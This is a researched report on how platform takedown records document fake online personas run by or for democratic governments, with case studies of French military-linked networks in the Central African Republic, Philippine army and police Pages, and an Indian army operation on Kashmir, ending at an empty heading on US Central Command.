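# Fake Online Personas Used by Democratic Governments: What Takedown Records Show

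## How takedown records are made and what they leave out

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a chosen audience believes or does. The operations discussed here hide who is behind them. Their basic tool is the persona, an invented person whom the operators present as real through one or more social media accounts. A persona might be a nurse or a graphic designer from Atlanta, with a name, a portrait, a short biography and a history of posts. Operators once wrote the text by hand and took the portraits from real people's profiles. From about 2019 many switched to GAN faces, which are portraits of people who do not exist. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, is a pair of models trained against each other. One produces images and the other tries to tell them from photographs, until the fakes pass as real. Newer generative models also write the posts and biographies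 and produce speech and video. A synthetic persona is one made wholly or partly with generative models.

Elected governments also use fake online personas, though public discussion focuses mostly on Russia, Iran and China. Platforms and journalists have traced networks of personas to people in the armed forces of the United States and France, and to contractors working for Israel's government. In this report, a state counts as a democracy if voters choose its national government in elections that the opposition has a real chance of winning. The United States, France, Israel, the Philippines and India meet that definition, though not everyone would accept the whole list. Indian governments win and lose office by election, but some organisations that grade countries on democracy no longer class India as one, largely because of pressure on the press and on critics of the government. The Indian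 cases therefore carry less weight as evidence about democracies.

Governments seldom admit to running personas, so most of the evidence comes from takedowns, in which a platform removes a whole network of accounts for deceptive behaviour. The takedown record consists of the platform's report, any dataset it releases and outsiders' analyses of that data.

Platforms began disclosing takedowns after the 2016 US election. François and douek (2021), in *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting*, write that the big platforms had no clear rules against covert campaigns, and no teams in charge of stopping them, until Congress and the press began asking how Russia's Internet Research Agency had used their services to pose as Americans. The first disclosures came out piecemeal in 2017. By the end of 2018, Facebook, Twitter, Google and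 Reddit had each adopted a standing disclosure policy, and all four policies differed.

### From a lead to a published report

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, removes networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people, which it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB). Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) states that the company judges conduct, not content, and treats foreign and domestic networks alike. The rule can therefore cover a network that posts only accurate news, but not a real person who lies under their own name. The shorter definition on Meta's *Security* page adds that fake accounts must be central to the network and that the network must aim to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal. Meta's staff must decide whether each case meets these conditions. *Inauthentic Behavior Report* (Gleicher, 2020) acknowledged that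 Meta also acts against much deceptive activity that falls short of CIB, and promised regular reports on it. François and douek noted that a year later the first report was still the only one.

The lead that starts an investigation may come from Meta's own staff and automated systems or from outside. According to Meta's *January 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021), Meta found a network in Uganda because the Digital Forensic Research Lab, a group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, had spotted part of it. The 2026 report describes a Russian network that had invented a think tank, which Meta investigated after a lead from OpenAI. Google has credited the FBI with tips.

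Meta's investigators start with a few accounts and look for behavioural signals that link others to them, such as shared infrastructure or the same text posted from several accounts within a very short time. They then remove the whole network at once, because operators who lose accounts one by one can rebuild around the accounts that remain. Afterwards, Meta watches for attempts to return.

Meta's published entries follow a standard format. They give the country of origin, the audiences, the number of Facebook accounts, Pages, Groups and Instagram accounts removed, how many accounts followed them, and how much the operators spent on advertising and in which currencies, with a sentence or so on who was responsible. The follower figures don't show how many people read a post or believed it, and some followers may be fake. An Israeli for-hire network in the 2026 report ran clusters of automated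 accounts purely to make its main accounts look popular.

Meta has also given outside researchers access to the material from some takedowns. Graphika (a company that analyses social networks), the Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Stanford Internet Observatory have all written long studies from this material. These studies usually contain far more than the platform's own paragraph, including the personas' biographies, themes, posting hours and mistakes. No platform has explained how it picks its partners. François and douek compared the four companies in 2021 and found that what outsiders received varied widely.

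| Platform | Its own term | What qualified for disclosure | What outsiders received | Campaigns disclosed by 31 August 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Coordinated inauthentic behaviour | Coordinated networks centred on fake accounts, whoever ran them | Counts and sample posts; datasets for chosen research groups | 157 |
| Google | Coordinated influence operation campaigns | No published definition | A sentence or two per campaign, no data | 65 |
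| Twitter | Information operations | Manipulation that Twitter could reliably tie to a state | A public archive of accounts and posts | 38 |
| Reddit | Suspected manipulation | A loose category that also covered spam | Occasional highlights, usually with usernames | 3 |

A network can appear in one company's record and be missing from another's. Facebook disclosed a handful of networks run from inside the United States, including one tied to the political operative Roger Stone and another tied to the conservative group Turning Point USA. None appeared in the corresponding disclosures from Twitter or Google, even where reporters had confirmed that the campaign ran on several platforms.

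### The ladder of attribution

Attribution is a judgement about who ran or ordered an operation. Platforms word these judgements carefully, and readers who skim them often infer a stronger claim than the platform made.

The weakest claim is a country of origin, meaning where the platform believes people ran the network. A phrase such as "links to individuals in Russia" gives a location without identifying who employed those people.

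Stronger wording links the people behind a network to an institution. In December 2020 Facebook linked a network aimed at Mali and the Central African Republic to "individuals associated with the French military", and in 2022 Meta used almost the same phrase about the US military. This wording leaves open whether a commander approved the work, whether the people were soldiers or contractors, and which unit paid. Newspapers tend to shorten it to "the French army", which may well be true but goes further than Facebook's statement.

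Platforms sometimes link a network to a firm. In the January 2021 report, Meta linked a network aimed at Palestinians to individuals in Palestine and the United Arab Emirates, and a small part of it to people associated with Orientation Media, a new marketing firm in Belgium. Since 2022 it has attributed Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, to the Social Design Agency, a Moscow-linked public relations company. Naming a firm identifies who did the work, but the client can remain unknown. For influence-for-hire companies, which run deceptive campaigns for anyone who pays, the client's identity matters most.

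The most specific attributions name a command, ministry or agency. Platforms occasionally make them. *META CIB & Threat Dashboard*, an anonymous website that tabulates Meta's reports, lists a 2019 network attributed to the Pakistani military's public relations arm. More often, such an attribution requires evidence that a platform does not have. Meta can see logins, devices and payments for advertisements, but not a contract or an order. Facebook's first paper on the subject, in April 2017, said the company was "not in a position to make definitive attribution to the actors sponsoring this activity". Prosecutors, leaked documents and former officials can provide the missing evidence. The US Department of Justice, for example, tied Doppelganger's early infrastructure to ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by Moscow's city government.

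Platforms also differ in the proof they require before naming an actor. Facebook told researchers that it names one when it has high confidence, and Twitter said it does so when it can make a reliable attribution. Google had published no standard by 2021. Platforms sometimes name the wrong actor. In February 2019, after an independent researcher noticed an inconsistency, Twitter withdrew its claim that 228 accounts were connected to Russia and attributed them to Venezuela instead. Meta has also revised old cases. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) newly attributes Endless Mayfly, a persistent operation, to the International Union of Virtual Media, an Iranian body.

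### Two networks with European origins

Two entries in Meta's August 2026 report show how far apart origin and sponsorship can lie.

Meta lists the first network as originating in France and Spain. It targeted audiences in France, Mali, Chad, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Senegal, Cameroon, Burkina Faso and Côte d'Ivoire. Meta removed 8 Facebook accounts, 24 Pages and 6 Instagram accounts. About 184,200 accounts followed the Pages, and the operators spent around $21,400 on advertising, paid for mostly in US dollars. On those facts alone, it looks like a French operation in France's former sphere of influence, of the kind Facebook exposed in 2020.

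But the posts stirred up hostility to Ukraine in France and promoted military cooperation between Moscow and the Sahel. The operators used the same advertising images at the same time as other known Russian operations. Meta found links to foreign freelancers, "likely working on behalf of Russian individuals", and believes they were hired to hide the network's origin. This wording is tentative and does not attribute the network to the Russian state. Still, anyone who searched the record by country for French activity in the Sahel would find this network next to the French military one, though they worked for opposite sides. Meta had reported a similar practice in December 2025, when it said Russian operators were using freelance social media managers in Africa who did not know whom they were working for.

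The other entry concerns a network from Ukraine and Bulgaria with 72 Facebook accounts and 16 Instagram accounts. Its operators built news Pages and websites for ten countries, including the United States, Germany, Italy and Moldova. They used language models to write ordinary articles to run alongside the political ones, and created accounts for the fake journalists named in the bylines. The content urged support for Ukraine's military, warned of Russian influence in the European Union and attacked politicians the operators considered pro-Russian. Only about 500 accounts followed the network on Instagram.

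Meta's only statement about who was responsible is that its investigation "revealed links to a Ukrainian expat in Bulgaria". It names no ministry, army unit, firm or client. Elsewhere in the same report, the company says when it suspects that operators were secretly working for someone else, as with the freelancers in France and Spain and the Israeli network, which it assessed as probably working for several clients. It makes no such assessment here. The messages suited the government in Kyiv, but they would equally have suited a patriotic volunteer, a party donor or a contractor hoping to be noticed, so they do not show who was behind the network. On the published evidence, this is a pro-Ukrainian network run by someone with a Ukrainian background. Counting it as a Ukrainian government operation would be a guess, but Meta's silence does not rule out Kyiv's involvement.

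### What the country totals measure

Meta keeps a running count of the networks it disrupts. By August 2026, these networks had come from 81 countries and targeted at least 135. Russia was the most frequent source with 53 networks, followed by Iran with 41 and China with 14. Meta's 2024 figures for the same three countries, as quoted by Social Media Today, were 39, 31 and 11. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes them as the three leading sources of foreign influence globally.

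This count is not a reliable ranking of how much each state does. A Russian network of ten accounts and Pages aimed at Hungary counts the same as the Israeli network with more than 1,200. The listed origin can be the wrong country, as the French and Spanish case shows, and Meta does not explain how it counts a network whose operators were in one country and whose likely funders were in another. A country's total can also include operations its government did not run. The American figure includes Roger Stone's associates as well as a military network.

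The anonymous dashboard gives some idea of how much a country's ranking depends on the measure used. Its figures are only illustrative, because it is partly machine-written and its pages give different counts of the countries it covers. Through the end of 2025, it lists 36 Russian operations, 24 Iranian and 15 Chinese. The Chinese count is one higher than the number Meta itself reported eight months later. The United States has seven, India and Ukraine six each, Israel three and France two. By advertising spend, the United States ranks first in the same cases with $5.2 million, more than five times Russia's total. This is mainly because of CLS Strategies, a Washington public relations firm that worked on Latin American politics.

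The more serious problem is selection bias. The totals include only networks that someone looked for, found, classed as coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB) and reported publicly, and each of those steps is more likely for some countries than for others.

Platforms decide where to look. In September 2020 Sophie Zhang, a data scientist whom Facebook had just fired, wrote a memo accusing the company of failing to act on political manipulation around the world. ISD's *Hoodwinked* (2020) started from the memo and noted that outside researchers had raised the same concern for some time. François and douek likewise cite reporting that suggests Facebook's priorities followed geography and public relations. In their most telling example, an operation of Russian origin targeted France's 2017 presidential election with methods very similar to those behind the 2016 scandal in the United States. French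 lawmakers did not press the companies as Congress had, and no platform ever published detailed data on the operation.

Companies also have discretion over how they classify a network. A company is expected to publish a description of a network it labels CIB, but if it labels the same network spam, the accounts are only counted in a global total. As of 2021, Google and Twitter had both disclosed takedowns of a huge, clumsy China-based operation that researchers call Spamouflage, while Facebook's CIB reports had left it out without explanation. Meta acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, while the dozen networks for which its August 2026 report gives figures had 470 Facebook accounts in total. Most of the accounts in the global totals were surely ordinary spam and fraud, but outsiders cannot check where Meta drew the line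 between those and CIB.

Differences in skill also distort the totals, because undetected networks are not counted. Doppelganger is easy to count partly because it is crude. It runs large numbers of advertisements, and Meta's systems block most of them before anyone sees them. Patient operators with good language skills and separate equipment for each persona would leave far less to find. Rich democracies with large intelligence services could afford to work that way, but takedown records cannot show whether they do.

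Takedown records also depend partly on tips from governments, which have little reason to report themselves. US agencies pass leads to American platforms. French officials were emailing Facebook evidence of Russian campaigns in Africa while people associated with the French military ran personas in the same region. Such tips are informal, so they do not appear in the figures that platforms publish on government requests. François and douek describe the result as "name and shame" by proxy. Facebook still publicly reported the French network, and Meta later reported the American one, so pressure from friendly governments has not kept their networks out of the record altogether. The most likely effect is an undercount of democracies relative to Russia and Iran, but its size is unknown because nobody knows how many networks existed.

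### A thinner record since 2021

Independent researchers could once correct for some of these gaps by going back to the raw data. That has become much harder.

Twitter's archive, opened in October 2018, was the best source available because it offered complete posts and account details for every operation it covered, free to download. It covered only state-linked campaigns, and by October 2021 nothing had been added for about eight months. Scholars still depend on it. Shafin and Ahmed (2025), in *Toxicity in State Sponsored Information Operations*, analysed 56 million posts by 42,405 accounts, all from takedowns between 2018 and 2021. Of the 18 places of origin in their data, Spain, Catalonia and Mexico are the clearest democratic cases, with 539 accounts between them. The United States, France, Israel, India and the Philippines do not appear. Saeed, King and Huang (2025), in *ALETHEIA*,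 used data from a successor programme for vetted researchers, which stop in 2022, the year Elon Musk bought the company. They also say that the search interface researchers once used to collect ordinary users' tweets for comparison is obsolete.

Meta moved in the opposite direction for a while. Gleicher (2021), in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report*, announced that more researchers would get data on removed networks through a platform built on CrowdTangle, Meta's tool for tracking public posts. Meta shut CrowdTangle in 2024 and, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Need to Make Content Moderation Transparent*, has also ended partnerships with external researchers. According to Meta, CrowdTangle's replacement, the Meta Content Library, covers posts on Facebook Pages, groups and events, but includes posts from personal profiles only if the profiles are verified or have at least 100 followers.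 It therefore leaves out the many unverified personas that never reach 100 followers.

The Stanford Internet Observatory, which co-wrote several of the main studies of government-linked networks, lost its founding director and most of its staff, and Stanford wound down much of its work in 2024. The university denied that lawsuits and congressional inquiries were the cause. Researchers' remaining access to platform data varies by region. NetLab UFRJ, a laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, rates the transparency tools of Meta, YouTube, TikTok and LinkedIn as limited or meaningful in the European Union, where the law requires them, and as deficient or worse in Brazil. Several of the networks linked to democratic governments targeted people in Africa, Asia and Latin America, but researchers there cannot count on European rules to give them access to the data.

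Meta now publishes reports less often. Its list of them (Meta, 2026) shows monthly reports from early 2020, quarterly ones from 2022 and half-yearly ones from 2026, with none between May and December 2025. In August 2025 the company attributed that gap to a change of format. It said the half-yearly schedule was meant to match the timetable of the EU's Digital Services Act. Meta also promises less complete coverage than it once did. In the monthly reports, it promised to share information about all the CIB networks it had removed in the period. By its report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta (2025) was describing the contents as notable trends and investigations, "not meant to reflect the entirety of our security enforcements". That disclaimer covers all of Meta's security work, not only CIB, so it does not prove that the company now leaves CIB networks out. But readers can no longer infer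 that Meta found no American or French networks just because a recent report lists none.

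## Army-linked networks from France, the Philippines and India

In the last four months of 2020, when Facebook still promised to report every network it removed, the company exposed two that it linked to the armed forces of elected governments. In one, Filipinos posted for other Filipinos, and in the other, operators from France posted for people in Mali and the Central African Republic. In January 2022 Facebook removed a third network, which its investigators had traced to a corps of the Indian army, but did not announce the removal. Reporters revealed the case twenty months later.

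### France and Russia in the Central African Republic

France had kept troops in Mali since 2013 to fight jihadist groups. In the Central African Republic, another former French colony, its main rival for influence was Russia, particularly Yevgeny Prigozhin, the businessman who founded the Wagner mercenary group and the Internet Research Agency. On 15 December 2020, Facebook removed one French and two Russian networks. *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from France and Russia* (Gleicher and Agranovich, 2020) reported that the company's investigation had linked the French network to "individuals associated with French military". Facebook told the Associated Press, whose story NDTV carried, that it had never before acted against a network tied to individuals associated with a Western government.

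The operators posed as locals and wrote mostly in French and Arabic. Besides the two main countries, they posted about Niger, Burkina Faso, Algeria, Côte d'Ivoire and Chad. Facebook did not identify a unit or an order behind the operation. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory wrote the most detailed study, *More-Troll Kombat*, from material Facebook had shared. It contains no evidence that the French government or armed forces took part as institutions.

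The posts would have suited a military sponsor. Many praised Operation Barkhane, the French-led campaign against insurgents in the Sahel, and one shared a communiqué from the defence ministry. The activity ran from May 2018 to December 2020, targeted several countries at once, and also used at least 20 Twitter accounts and two YouTube channels. A patriotic amateur might have posted the same things but would have been less likely to sustain work on that scale. Somebody organised it, but the public evidence does not show at what level.

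Only two accounts appeared to use faces generated by a GAN (generative adversarial network). Graphika laid the two portraits over five faces from a website that generates them and found that the eyes lined up, as they tend to in GAN images. Other accounts used existing pictures. One had a picture of the boxer Muhammad Ali, another had a stock photograph, and a third had a series of pictures from a Czech fitness coach's Instagram profile.

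Facebook's updated figures for the three networks show how small the French one was.

| | French network | Russian network, mainly Central African Republic | Russian network, mainly Libya, Sudan and Syria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook accounts | 84 | 61 | 197 |
| Pages | 6 | 29 | 122 |
| Groups | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Instagram accounts | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| Accounts following the Pages | about 4,700 | about 263,000 | about 5.7 million |
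| Accounts in the Groups | about 1,400 | about 29,000 | about 64,500 |
| Advertising | none reported | about $38,000 | about $186,000 |

A single Page about Mali had nearly all of the French Pages' followers. The operators tried to make up for this by posting the same item up to 31 times in other people's groups, but these posts typically got fewer than 20 likes or shares. One persona's Twitter poll about the Malian army drew one vote.

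The French personas aimed at the Central African Republic date from January 2019. At first they posted about French and European contributions to peace, the progress of the country's army and, occasionally, Russian mining interests. The French operators changed what they posted after Facebook announced on 30 October 2019 that it had removed several Prigozhin-linked networks in Africa. Within three weeks they had released the first video from Bangui Square, an invented outlet, in which a caricature Russian in a fur hat pays for a news article. A day later, the account with Muhammad Ali's picture created a Facebook group called "Anti fake news Centrafrique" and posted a meme there about Facebook's announcement.

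After losing most of their accounts for the country in a takedown, the Russian operators created more than 40 new accounts and Pages between January and March 2020. Graphika interprets this as rebuilding, not as a response to the French. But the two sides were soon posting in the same groups and investigating each other. The main French persona, "Martin Kossipé", argued that Russian trolls ran a page called Futurs Leaders Africains because it listed a Russian phone number. He also used an image search to show that an account promoting the page had taken its portrait from Getty Images. In October 2020, a Russian persona used the same kind of search to dispute a claim that Russia had shipped a billion dollars in cash to the country. The screenshots it posted as proof had a timestamp in Cyrillic, which pointed to a Russian-speaking operator.

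Many of these accusations were correct, but others targeted bystanders, including the user who had made the claim about the billion dollars and seems to have belonged to neither operation. Russian personas also attacked Corbeau News, a local outlet critical of Russia, and one posed as a repentant former journalist there.

French and Russian personas also began sharing each other's posts, and at least four French accounts became Facebook friends with at least three Russian ones. Graphika could not establish why. In May 2020 a Russian persona called "Eric Humez", whose portrait came from a Nigerian user of the Russian social network VK, wrote that Kossipé had sent him a private message inviting him to write for a team of pan-African journalists. Humez said the team turned out to oppose only Russia, and he named three accounts as French fakes. Only two of them were in Facebook's takedown. The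 only source for the story of the invitation is Humez, a fake account. If the story is true, a French operator tried to recruit a Russian troll, either by mistake or as a trap.

Both sides used doctored evidence. French personas circulated a photograph that supposedly showed 1,000 Russian mercenaries arriving secretly in Africa. It actually showed Russian military medics landing in Kyrgyzstan to help with Covid-19, and someone had flipped it and changed the colours. The personas also added the silhouette of an armed white man to a photograph of Congolese gold miners. A Russian account posted a letter on United Nations notepaper accusing France of arming militias. Graphika suspected that the Russian operation had forged it.

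The French and Russian operations differed in who did the work and how far they went into elections. The Russians relied on people in the Central African Republic and South Africa to produce content and run accounts, paid for advertisements, and openly backed President Faustin-Archange Touadéra for re-election in the vote of 27 December. Graphika found no French posts about the candidates and concluded that the French had stopped short of electoral interference. The difference is real but narrower than it sounds, because the French accounts posted claims that Russia might be interfering in that election, according to Gleicher and Agranovich. Those claims were hardly neutral, since the Russians were backing the incumbent.

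The French effort failed in its aim of countering Russian influence. Its "Anti fake news Centrafrique" group had 34 members and the most popular Bangui Square video had 151 views, while the Russians' Page for Touadéra had 50,000 followers. Ben Nimmo, then Graphika's head of investigations, told reporters that neither side had built much of an audience in the country, according to The African Mirror. His assessment is consistent with the Page's follower count because operators can inflate such counts, and the Page's posts typically drew only 100 to 300 reactions unless the operators paid to promote them.

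In 2018, research units of the French foreign and armed forces ministries published a joint report on information manipulation. The report, which Graphika quotes, warned that secret attempts to manipulate the manipulators could, if exposed, ruin the credibility of whoever made them and strengthen their opponents. When Facebook exposed the network, the French military made no immediate comment, according to the AFP story in Inquirer's *Facebook closes disinformation accounts linked to French military* (2020). Ten months later, the armed forces minister, Florence Parly, presented a doctrine for military influence online in a speech that her ministry published.

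France's position in the region later collapsed. The last French troops left Mali in August 2022, and DFRLab's *The disinformation landscape in West Africa and beyond* (2023) describes a surge of anti-French and pro-Russian feeling over the same period. A network this small is unlikely to have caused or slowed that change. In June 2025 Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, described a covert pro-Russian operation that had aimed AI-generated posts at French speakers in Africa. According to Sunday Tribune (2025), the agency linked the operation to African Initiative, a Russian news agency that operates openly on the continent, and thought Moscow was probably directing it.

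### Soldiers and invented citizens' groups in the Philippines

Three months before the French takedown, Facebook removed a network whose operators and audience were both in the Philippines. Gleicher (2020), in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, reported "links to Philippine military and Philippine police". Facebook thus linked the network to two institutions, whereas it linked the French network only to individuals associated with a single institution. It also removed the Philippine network under its rule against deceptive behaviour on behalf of a "foreign or government entity". Because the network was purely domestic, only the "government" part of that rule could apply, so Facebook was in effect saying that the operators had acted for a government body. It didn't say which unit was involved or who gave the orders.

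In October, Facebook updated its count for the Philippine network to 64 Facebook accounts, 32 Pages and 33 Instagram accounts. About 209,000 accounts followed the Pages, more than forty times the French figure, and the operators had spent around $1,300 on advertising, paid in Philippine pesos. They wrote in Filipino and English, mainly about the Communist Party of the Philippines and its armed wing, the New People's Army, which has fought the government since 1969. They also attacked youth activists and the opposition. Facebook credited Rappler, an independent Philippine news organisation, and local civil society groups with alerting it to part of the network.

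The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) saw about three-quarters of the material before Facebook removed it. Its analysis, *Facebook removes inauthentic assets linked to the Philippine military* (2020), covers 23 Pages, which had published 5,548 posts since August 2015 at a steadily rising rate. The largest Page had 59,523 followers. The Pages' 374 videos had 25 million views, about 10 million of them directly from the Pages' own posts. View counts do not measure persuasion, but many Filipinos evidently saw this material, whereas one cannot say that many Central Africans saw Bangui Square.

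DFRLab found that most of the user accounts it saw in this network were personal ones with long histories. Many seemed to belong to serving soldiers, and DFRLab reported no generated or stolen portraits. The operators' main deception was to present the Pages as independent. "Hands Off Our Children", for example, described itself as a group of mothers fighting terrorist recruitment and had more than 20,000 followers. Alexandre Cabales, the chief of the Army Social Media Center, helped administer a private group linked to it, using an account with a slightly altered name. He was also the registered owner of the website of Kalinaw News, which the army openly runs and many of the Pages promoted. Facebook left Kalinaw News's own Page up, perhaps because it disclosed its connection to the army.

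Cabales and two other account holders ran a private Facebook group with "social media operation training" in its title, but outsiders could not see its discussions. DFRLab also found two clusters of Pages publishing identical posts within a minute of each other, but little sign of coordination in the rest of the network. Even so, Cabales, whose job was to improve the public's view of the army, helped administer groups tied to Pages that hid their connection to it. No comparable details have emerged about the French personas, whose operators remain anonymous.

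The Philippine operators also put individuals at risk. Many of the Pages engaged in red-tagging, or branding critics as communists or terrorists, usually without evidence. Several accused Sarah Elago, an opposition member of the House of Representatives, of recruiting students for the New People's Army. They used a doctored photograph of her in a police line-up, an image AFP's fact-checkers had already debunked in June 2020. Human Rights Watch has warned that red-tagged people are at greater risk of being killed, and two activists, Randall Echanis and Zara Alvarez, were murdered in August 2020. DFRLab cites the murders to show how dangerous red-tagging is, but does not claim that these Pages led to them.

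When an army deceives foreigners, it does its own country some diplomatic damage and pollutes their public debate, but when it deceives its own citizens, it also has power over them. In July 2020 President Rodrigo Duterte signed an anti-terrorism law that lets a government council designate people as terrorists. The Philippine Pages campaigned for the law and called its critics supporters of terrorism. A month after the signing, the head of the armed forces said he hoped to use the law to regulate social media. People linked to the security forces were secretly promoting wider powers for those forces and denouncing the citizens against whom the powers might be used. The French personas did not pose this threat to people in Bamako or Bangui, although French soldiers were deployed in the region.

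Duterte responded by attacking Facebook. "You cannot lay down a policy for my government," he said in a televised meeting on 28 September, according to SunStar (2020). He added that he had allowed the company to operate in the country hoping it would help, and asked what purpose it served if the government could not use it to advocate something for the good of the people. BenarNews' *Duterte Rips Facebook After it Removed Accounts Linked to Philippine Military, Police* noted that he did not directly address the alleged link to the army and police. But his complaint makes most sense if he thought the Pages were doing the government's work.

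The speaker of the House of Representatives promised an inquiry into whether Facebook had harmed Filipinos' freedom of expression, Asian Journal reported. The military responded more mildly, saying it would review its members' social media accounts, according to a news report in CIMPLE's database. Facebook and DFRLab had already published their findings by the time Duterte made his threats, so the threats came too late to keep the case out of the record.

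### Invented Kashmiris

India and Pakistan both claim all of Kashmir, and each controls part of it. In August 2019 Prime Minister Narendra Modi's government revoked the autonomy of the Indian part, sent in more troops and cut off the internet. Over the next two and a half years, a network of Twitter accounts, mostly posing as contented Kashmiris, praised the results.

Twitter suspended the network in March 2022 and later gave the data to vetted researchers. It did not publicly attribute the network to anyone, and told the researchers only that it presumed the accounts had been in India and the United States. One recipient was the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra. According to its analysis, *Inauthentic accounts increasingly shaping South Asian social media* (The Strategist, 2022), the data contained 1,198 accounts and more than 360,000 tweets, mostly in English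 and Hindi. The operators flooded #RedForKashmir, a hashtag that opponents of the 2019 decision had made popular, with harmless posts or praise for the army, and pushed #GreenForKashmir as a rival. They also promoted independence for Balochistan, a Pakistani province with its own separatist movement. Genuine users mostly ignored the tweets.

*My Heart Belongs to Kashmir*, the Stanford Internet Observatory's study of the same data, did not name a culprit either, because the researchers lacked firm evidence. But according to the Indian news site The Wire, the study found that the content matched the aims of the Chinar Corps, the main Indian army force in the Kashmir Valley, and that the corps' official account was the seventh most mentioned or retweeted in the network. The operators had copied the accounts' portraits from elsewhere on the internet. One came from a user of Fiverr, a marketplace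 for freelancers. Jibran Nazir, a Kashmiri journalist, later found his own face on two accounts celebrating the region's new prosperity. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn quoted a tweet from one of the accounts accusing Pakistan's military of training 4,000 specialists in information warfare.

Joseph Menn and Gerry Shih of the Washington Post supplied the missing attribution in a September 2023 report, reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. Facebook's investigators had found a parallel network on Facebook in about late 2020. Its accounts posted in bursts, used similar wording and shared technical traces. Investigators used location data to trace some of them to an Indian army building. The operators had also repeatedly tagged the Chinar Corps' official account, which suggests that they weren't trying very hard to hide. Facebook and Twitter employees told the reporters that the accounts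 in Twitter's dataset belonged to the same operation.

This attribution is the most specific of the three, since it names a corps, and also the hardest for an outsider to check. It rests on current and former employees, most of them anonymous, who described data nobody else has seen. Facebook told the Post it had not preserved the accounts. But four people involved gave consistent versions, Facebook did not dispute them, and a security official who had recently served in Kashmir confirmed that the network existed, calling it a failed attempt to counter Pakistani narratives. Together with the circumstantial evidence from Stanford, this makes a strong case.

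Kashmir does not fit neatly into either the foreign or the domestic category. The personas posed as Kashmiris, but the languages of their tweets suggest an audience of other Indians and foreigners. At least 43 tweets contained some version of the sentence "My religion is Islam, but my culture is Hinduism." Shelby Grossman, one of the Stanford researchers, told The Wire that such a network can make it look as if Kashmiris hold certain political opinions. Real Kashmiris had limited means of contradicting that impression. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ 2019) analyzed the legal notices behind Twitter's blocking of tweets in India and found that accounts focusing on Kashmir had posted hundreds of thousands of the tweets blocked since August 2017. Indian authorities were thus getting tweets from real accounts about Kashmir blocked during the same years in which, on the Post's evidence,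 the army was running the fake personas.

As in the Philippines, the operators targeted named citizens. Two accounts, KashmirTraitors and KashmirTraitor1, existed mainly to denounce reporters, activists and politicians. They called the journalist Qazi Shibli a traitor, gave his year of birth and wrote that he had been detained many times. Shibli told the Post that many of his staff left because of the attacks and that sources and even friends became afraid to talk to him. Another target, the magazine founder Fahad Shah, was later arrested on charges that included glorifying terrorism and was in prison when the Post's report came out. The police had detained Shibli before the tweets about him, and no public evidence shows that the accounts caused either man's arrest, though their accusations closely resembled the state's.

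### How the Kashmir takedown stayed secret

Facebook's investigators took a couple of months to map the network and then asked to remove it. Executives in the New Delhi office objected. According to Menn and Shih, the executives warned against antagonising a sovereign government over its actions in territory it controlled, asked to consult local lawyers, and said they could face arrest and treason charges. The dispute lasted about a year, and the operation continued during that time. By 24 May 2021, Facebook's team had probably known about the operation for months. That day, 28 of the Twitter accounts took 32 minutes to share a post about Pakistan's treatment of Uyghur refugees.

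The fear had some basis. During a dispute in 2021 over tweets by protesting farmers, Indian officials sent police to the home of Twitter's head in India and anti-terrorism units to two of the company's offices, and some publicly threatened its executives with jail. Two former Facebook executives said they believed their Indian colleagues were truly afraid, although no legal action followed.

Facebook also had commercial and political reasons not to act. It has more users in India than the United States has people, and its New Delhi executives included people with ties to Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). The office had also resisted action in cases where nobody mentioned treason. The Caravan's *How Facebook delayed action on inauthentic accounts benefitting BJP MP Vinod Sonkar* describes a network of about fifty accounts that Sophie Zhang, a data scientist whom Facebook later fired, had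 tried to get removed. Facebook approved the takedown, then refused to act after learning that the network included the account of Sonkar, a sitting BJP member of parliament. Facebook later said that it had removed many of the accounts but could not establish that the politician's page was part of the network. Fear alone therefore doesn't explain the year's delay, though the Post's evidence doesn't show how much of it was commercial.

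Facebook was deadlocked, so its investigators passed the findings to Twitter, hoping it would act first and draw some of the government's anger. Twitter did nothing, citing technical problems. Former employees told the Post that Twitter held back because the police raids had scared off firms it needed to promote its service in India, and because it had just promised investors user growth that it could achieve only there. Yoel Roth, Twitter's former head of safety, wrote that lawyers had warned that staff in India might be charged with sedition.

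Nick Clegg, then Meta's vice president of global affairs, finally decided in favour of the investigators. On 28 January 2022 the company removed the fake accounts and the official Chinar Corps pages they had worked with. It restored the official pages after the army complained in public. The Wire quotes the Indian Express as saying, in defence of the official accounts, that the army vetted every post and shared nothing objectionable. The army said nothing in public about the fake accounts, but the Post reported that it defended them in private meetings with both companies as necessary to combat Pakistani disinformation.

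The Indian executives also asked Facebook not to announce the takedown. Clegg and the chief legal officer, Jennifer Newstead, agreed, and had the company change its policy so that it would disclose takedowns unless doing so would endanger employees. The next quarterly report, in April, listed networks aimed at users in Iran, Azerbaijan, Ukraine and several other countries, but left out India. When the Post asked about this, a spokesperson replied only that Facebook prohibits coordinated inauthentic behaviour, hate speech and incitement, and enforces its policies globally.

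A company can reasonably withhold a takedown announcement to keep its staff out of prison, but this exception gives the most protection to the governments that frighten local employees the most. France made no known threats, and Facebook published its findings on the French network. Duterte threatened Facebook only after it had published its findings on the Philippine one. Indian officials had already shown they could act against a platform's staff, and Facebook left the Indian army's network out of its reports. That omission is an example of the selection bias that affects the whole takedown record.

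Pressure can also determine which networks investigators look for. Brian Fishman, a former US Army counterterrorism expert who worked at Facebook until 2021, told the Post that if you have limited time and expect political trouble in one country, you "might spend your time investigating in Azerbaijan" instead. He called this a chilling effect. India has since reappeared in the company's reports as a target. Meta's report for the second and third quarters of 2025 included case summaries of operations aimed at India, Poland and Moldova. Readers of such reports cannot tell whether the company has used the exception again.

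## The US Central Command personas removed in 2022

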